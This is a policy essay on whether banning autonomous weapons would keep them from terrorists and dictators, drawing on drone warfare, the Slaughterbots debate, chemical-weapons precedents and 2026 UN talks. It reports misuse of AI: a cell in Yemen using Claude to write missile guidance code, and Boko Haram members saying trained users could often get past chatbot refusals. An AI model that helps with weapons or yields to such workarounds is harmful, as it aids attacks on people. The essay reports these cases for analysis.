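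The absence of evidence that armed groups have used autonomous weapons is fairly weak evidence that they haven't. As with the Chasiv Yar claim, there may be no video to check, and investigators rarely get to examine wreckage in the Sahel as they do in Ukraine. An isolated experiment could easily have gone unnoticed, but a sustained campaign with autonomous weapons would be much harder to miss because ACLED, UN experts and journalists follow these wars closely.

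There is better evidence of people trying to develop advanced weapons with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the American AI company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved a weapons engineering cell in Houthi-controlled Yemen. Its members used Claude, the company's AI model, in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for a rocket and longer-range missiles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. AGSI's *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield* points out that Anthropic did not attribute the work to the Houthis themselves. Guidance code steers a missile towards a target, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the cell wanted software to choose the target.

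Two of the company's other cases were in Russia, and they included freelancers working on an autonomous swarm of one-way attack drones. That is much closer to what the letter described, but freelancers are not an armed group, and these were developing a swarm rather than using one. The case suggests that some of the people working on such weapons are outside any army or large arms company, which was not among the letter's predictions.

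### Chatbots in Boko Haram

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published the first field study of how an active terrorist organisation uses AI. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeastern Nigeria in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

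Former members of both main factions said they had used commercial chatbots to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons and explosives, protect their communications and review what had gone wrong. One former fighter said commanders had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 men where they would once have sent 200. Each faction had specialist teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to the teams, which sent back answers. Islamic State operatives gave ISWAP laptops and paid subscriptions and ran training sessions, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Interviewees said that chatbots sometimes refused dangerous requests but that trained users could often get round the refusals.

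The study is good evidence that the factions organised themselves around AI, because former members of rival factions described similar arrangements. It is weaker evidence that AI made them more dangerous, because Juelich did not measure that effect. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that she did not claim AI had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Her interviewees had left the group and were recalling events mostly from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then.

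Some interviewees said that AI had helped them make better armed drones. But the Islamic State was sending drone trainers to ISWAP in the same period, and a former fighter who saw the drones improve would struggle to tell whether the chatbots or the trainers had caused the improvement. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits the interviewees' accounts better than a sudden leap would.

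A chatbot is not an autonomous weapon, although one former member told Juelich, in a remark quoted by ADF Magazine, that it was "like a human robot". Even if all of Juelich's interviewees are right, Boko Haram gets only advice from chatbots, while commanders decide whom to attack and fighters carry out the attacks. The connection to the letter is indirect, because a group that can get help with code needs fewer engineers to build or adapt targeting software, and the Yemen cell was already using AI to replace engineers.

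Kempkey and colleagues found that human skill, and not AI knowledge, has passed from one conflict to another so far. They describe two channels, fighters who travel to a war zone to learn and states that pass capabilities to groups they support. The drone record has examples of both, in the cartel members in Ukraine and the Iranian advisers in Yemen. Juelich's study complicates the finding, because it found that knowledge of AI was moving between jihadist groups through the same sort of contacts. The two findings are compatible if AI knowledge means the ability to build AI into weapons. The Islamic State's training in Nigeria was in how to question a chatbot, and nobody in these accounts handed over software that finds targets.

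Such software can also spread without teachers, however. Anthropic reported that hackers linked to the Russian state had stolen a complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. An armed group would find it harder than a state to use the stolen code, but if it succeeded, it would not have to send anyone to a war zone to learn.

### Do armed groups need autonomy?

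Sceptics have a good argument that armed groups have little reason to spend money on autonomous software, which needs testing and updating, when a human pilot can already hit a truck. JNIM and the FLA have threatened airfields and convoys with piloted drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, and ISWAP still does most of its killing with guns, bombs and vehicles.

Another advantage of using pilots is that their drones send back video. The Islamic State used drone footage to recruit and to exaggerate its strength, and the Malian groups post theirs online. If a drone flies without a data link, the group has no footage to publish unless somebody recovers the drone or films the attack from elsewhere.

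An armed group might want autonomy mainly to avoid jamming, since a drone that finds its own target doesn't need a control link. Many African armies still lack good defences against drones, so their enemies have had little reason to look for an alternative to remote control. Better defences could change that. Mali's foreign minister called adapting to drone attacks "a critical issue" in November 2026, and Allen's *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* urges African governments to build layered defences.

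Some of the FLA's drones already avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands in place of a radio signal. Soldiers in Ukraine used the method first. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot keeps control and the group needs no targeting software. For a single attack on a vehicle or a checkpoint, fibre is likely to be the better choice over autonomy for some time.

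Armed groups could also run short of trained pilots. They have repeatedly brought in outsiders to teach drone skills, which suggests they lack enough skilled people of their own. But the FLA's course took only 30 days, and no account describes a group unable to use its drones for lack of pilots. A shortage would start to matter if a group wanted to launch dozens of drones at once, because each drone needs its own pilot even when a cable protects it from jamming. Small groups that want to launch many drones against defended targets therefore have the clearest reason to want autonomous weapons. Most attacks recorded so far needed neither large numbers of drones nor a way through serious defences.

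## Would a ban keep autonomous weapons from terrorists and dictators?

A ban could make autonomous weapons harder for terrorists to get, but it would do much less about dictators. A terrorist group has to buy its weapons, steal them, receive them from a sponsor or build them in a workshop, and if states stopped production there would be fewer to buy or steal. A dictator can refuse to sign the treaty and build the weapons with his state's budget, factories and engineers.

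### What a dictator would gain

Rulers who use force against their own people need other people to apply it, and sometimes those people refuse. In December 1989 Romania's army changed sides during an uprising, and Nicolae Ceaușescu was executed three days later. With autonomous weapons, a ruler could replace many of his soldiers with a few technicians, so he would depend on the loyalty of far fewer people.

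A dictator might not even have to use autonomous weapons to benefit from them. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, who argued that the threat of automated violence could "keep tyrants in power" with little or no actual violence. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, also argues that software would struggle to tell violent protesters from peaceful ones and could not calm a crowd by talking to it. These limits give a law-abiding police force good reason to avoid such weapons, but they would not deter a ruler who wants to frighten all protesters, including peaceful ones.

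The counterargument is that repression already works with police, guns and surveillance. In May 1989, a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in and killed at least several hundred people. A ruler whose forces obey him gains little from autonomous weapons. A ruler whose troops are wavering would gain the most, but he would also take on new risks. His technicians could refuse to work, a foreign supplier could stop sending updates, and hackers could turn the weapons against him, a danger that Russell says military planners already take seriously.

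Autonomous weapons might also make elected governments more stable by helping them fight insurgents. In the online discussion of *On AI Weapons*, one participant replied that decent but weak governments couldn't afford enough of the weapons, and that people rebel less often against such governments anyway. On that view abusive rulers would gain more, but nobody can test this yet.

No government is publicly known to have used an autonomous weapon on its own population. Human Rights Watch lists France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory among the places where drones have recorded protesters, but those drones were used for surveillance. The closest case is the unconfirmed one in Libya, where the targets were fighters in a civil war.

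A treaty probably couldn't stop a determined government from building autonomous weapons. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Weaver (2017), a computer security researcher whose company develops cheap autonomous drones, estimated that "even North Korea" could make small ones with a little smuggling. A ban would have more effect on rulers without an arms industry, provided that drone-exporting countries joined it.

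### Ackerman's objection

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, opposed a ban even before the 2015 letter. In *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, he called the group's proposal for one a mistake. The week the letter was launched, he argued that no ban could stop technology this cheap. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* quotes his main reason, that companies want small drones that fly longer, carry more and need less supervision, as armies do. He wrote that nobody is going to halt that research because "everybody wants delivery drones".

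Russell, Tegmark and Walsh defended the ban in the same magazine about a week later. Ackerman's point about delivery drones doesn't refute Walsh's argument about supply, because a company that sells delivery drones is not selling finished weapons. It does suggest that terrorists' remaining development work would get easier every year. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, sympathised with the ban but had the same worry. He told Gizmodo that it was "a short hop from innocent research to weaponization" (*Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*).

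Ackerman also thought that armed robots might eventually identify enemy fighters better than soldiers do, in which case engineers should be making them ethical. An August 2015 article listed by Georgia Tech (2015) likewise called a ban premature because such systems might reduce civilian casualties. Vice's writer, who was glad somebody had made the case against the letter, pointed out that this argument works only if programmers and commanders care about sparing civilians. It is a serious argument about a disciplined army, but it doesn't apply to the terrorists, dictators and warlords in the letter, who don't care about sparing civilians.

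### *Slaughterbots* and its critic

By 2017 Russell had decided that the campaign needed pictures, because news outlets kept illustrating autonomous weapons with the robots from the *Terminator* films, which encouraged people to think of them as science fiction. With money from the Future of Life Institute, he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film that premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva that November. In it, the head of an arms company shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills, and says that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell recalled that many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying that such weapons were 25 or 30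 years away.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered the film in IEEE Spectrum that December. He accepted that the technology existed. But according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an extract published by the think tank where he worked, he found the film great as propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to:

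- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no defence against them works;
- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

He judged these to be somewhere between questionable and "completely fanciful".

Russell and Tegmark replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, two colleagues from the institute. They went through Scharre's points in turn, but the main disagreement was over whether autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They still thought this plausible, because a few people can launch as many of the weapons as they have. They also argued that history contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would fail. Scharre answered that February in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018). He wrote that people who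 agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. Nearly nine years of events now bear on his four assumptions.

Scharre has been right about mass production so far. Russia and Ukraine use small drones in bulk, but a person still picks the target for nearly all of them. Three years after the film, a sceptic discussing *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like the film's, and took this as a sign that they were "not so easy or useful". Russell's counterexample is the Kargu, which a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled before the film came out. But the Kargu-2 is the size of a dinner plate, and its maker did not design it for massacring civilians. Scharre's wording is too narrow, though,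 because a government needn't intend mass killing. An army could buy a million autonomous drones to fight another army, and whoever got hold of them afterwards could use them on a city.

Scharre wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" would defeat the drones in the film. Soldiers in Ukraine do use nets, yet small drones still cause most of the wounds there. Weaver was concerned about civilians. The Pentagon was funding research on protecting convoys from swarms, but he saw no equivalent effort for cities, where police can't fill the air with bullets and a million-dollar system is far too expensive. Scharre's objection is more convincing for a prepared building than for a crowd in the street.

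Keeping weapons from terrorists depends partly on whether governments try to. Iran wanted the Houthis to have long-range drones and gave them the designs. Accidental losses have mattered less than deliberate transfers, and no documented loss involved an autonomous weapon. But few autonomous weapons exist, so governments have had little chance to lose any.

Hamas showed in October 2023 that a terrorist group can mount a large coordinated attack. It took thousands of men, who killed about 1,200 people in Israel, mostly with guns and other weapons they carried. Drones helped to blind the border defences but did little of the killing. Scharre (2018) had mentioned the 13 drones sent against Russia's bases in Syria and three remote-controlled boats used against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more attacks of this kind, on a larger scale, with greater autonomy and eventually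 with swarms, though he thought mass destruction unlikely. The numbers have grown as he predicted, but the swarms have not appeared, and no armed group has come close to mass destruction with drones.

### What a ban could and couldn't remove

Scharre trusted governments to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but he wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Both claims can be true if the crude weapons are much less effective than the military ones. Neither side of the dispute thinks a ban would remove hobby drones or published software. They disagree about how much safer people would be if terrorists had only those, and no state-built weapons.

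Weaver's cost estimate gives a rough idea of how much large orders from states lower the price of each drone. He thought that with a budget of $10 million he could make small autonomous drones for about $200 each, if he made enough of them. If the $10 million is a one-off development cost, a group that wants a thousand drones pays about $10,200 for each, while an army that wants a million pays about $210. A ban that prevented the large orders would keep the weapon expensive for everybody. But it would be less effective once an army had written good targeting software, because a group that stole a copy would avoid much of the development cost. A ban agreed in 2028 would therefore achieve less than one agreed in 2015.

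A ban on autonomous weapons would also let an army keep a huge stock of drones with terminal guidance, as long as a person picked each target. Turning some of these into autonomous weapons might take new software but no new aircraft. An inspector who counted the drones in a warehouse could not tell whether they were autonomous.

In late 2019, a group that included opponents of a ban met at Tegmark's house and considered a rule that would be easier to check. It would set a minimum weight and explosive load for autonomous weapons, which would outlaw small drones for killing people but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell, who was there, compared this to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams and which he says still roughly holds. He still preferred a total ban, writing that manufacturers would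 keep pushing against a size limit and that a black market would probably appear.

Scharre also questioned whether a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they pick out their victims quite precisely. The treaty that Human Rights Watch now proposes would cover them, because it would prohibit weapons that target people, as well as any that operate without meaningful human control.

### The chemical weapons test

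Campaigners often cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that a ban can work. The treaty, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 member countries to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. As a result, terrorists have far fewer state stocks to steal from.

In March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the attack was not a failure of the treaty, but a ban on state stockpiles would not have prevented it because the cult made the sarin itself. Aum had a great deal of money, trained chemists and its own plant, yet it killed far fewer people than the Oklahoma City truck bomb a month later, which killed 168. Keeping state-made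 chemical weapons away from terrorists improves safety so much because private groups find it hard to make and use their own well. An autonomous drone is made from legal parts and software that people can copy, so the same kind of ban would probably improve safety less.

Syria shows that a dictator may give up weapons under a treaty and still use them later. Bashar al-Assad's government stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. That August, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and Western governments blamed his forces. Under threat of American air strikes, he joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that his air force had used sarin in 2017, as well as chlorine.

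Robert Marks, an engineer writing in Mind Matters, cited Assad as evidence that treaties are useful only "among the honorable". That goes too far, since Assad did hand over most of a large chemical arsenal. But he did so under threat of force, and inspectors had physical stocks to remove. Neither condition would be easy to reproduce for software.

Russell calls the chemical and biological bans "quite effective" and attributes this partly to their moral simplicity. He thinks the history of biological weapons is the better argument for persuading a great power. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that such weapons would become cheap and widespread. In 1969 his successor, Richard Nixon, gave them up because he was convinced they would make the United States less secure. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed but secretly built a vast biological weapons programme.

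The chemical weapons treaty also applies indirectly to private groups, because each member must make the banned activities a crime at home. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all countries to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, but there is no equivalent treaty or resolution for autonomous weapons.

### The law after November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

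On 21 November 2026, a week-long CCW conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start in 2026, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had unsuccessfully proposed launching them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Tegmark complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

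Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favour of a binding treaty in 2025. Activists in Geneva accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Russell had described the same opposition from the two countries in 2022, with some support from Britain, Israel and Australia.

American policy has moved further from a ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Defense Department memo in January apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Anthropic said it would not agree to fully autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the company designated a "supply chain risk" and signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. A company's refusal is a weak substitute for a law if the government can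 turn to another supplier.

The CCW talks have dealt with terrorists mainly through the duties of states. In 2019 the members adopted 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including one that governments should consider the risk of terrorist groups acquiring a new weapon when they develop or buy it. Human Rights Watch also includes no separate rule on armed groups among the main obligations it proposes for a treaty, though its ban on production would reduce the supply of weapons to them. Simpson, who prefers regulation to a ban, wants "serious efforts" on domestic and international arms control, which could deal more directly with exports and the security of stockpiles.

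Dictators could benefit from a gap in the convention's usual scope. A 2001 amendment extended the CCW to civil wars, where its rules bind rebels as well as governments, but not to riots and similar disturbances. Unless the members chose a wider scope for a new agreement, it might apply to JNIM, which is unlikely to obey it, but not to a president who sends drones against demonstrators. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing too. The UN's Human Rights Committee said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly, but its interpretations don't bind states as a treaty does.

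Supporters of a ban could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least two dozen countries outside the CCW attended the Assembly's talks in May 2025. But a treaty made there would bind only the countries that joined. Russia and the United States could stay out, keep building the weapons and supply them to militias or dictators they support.
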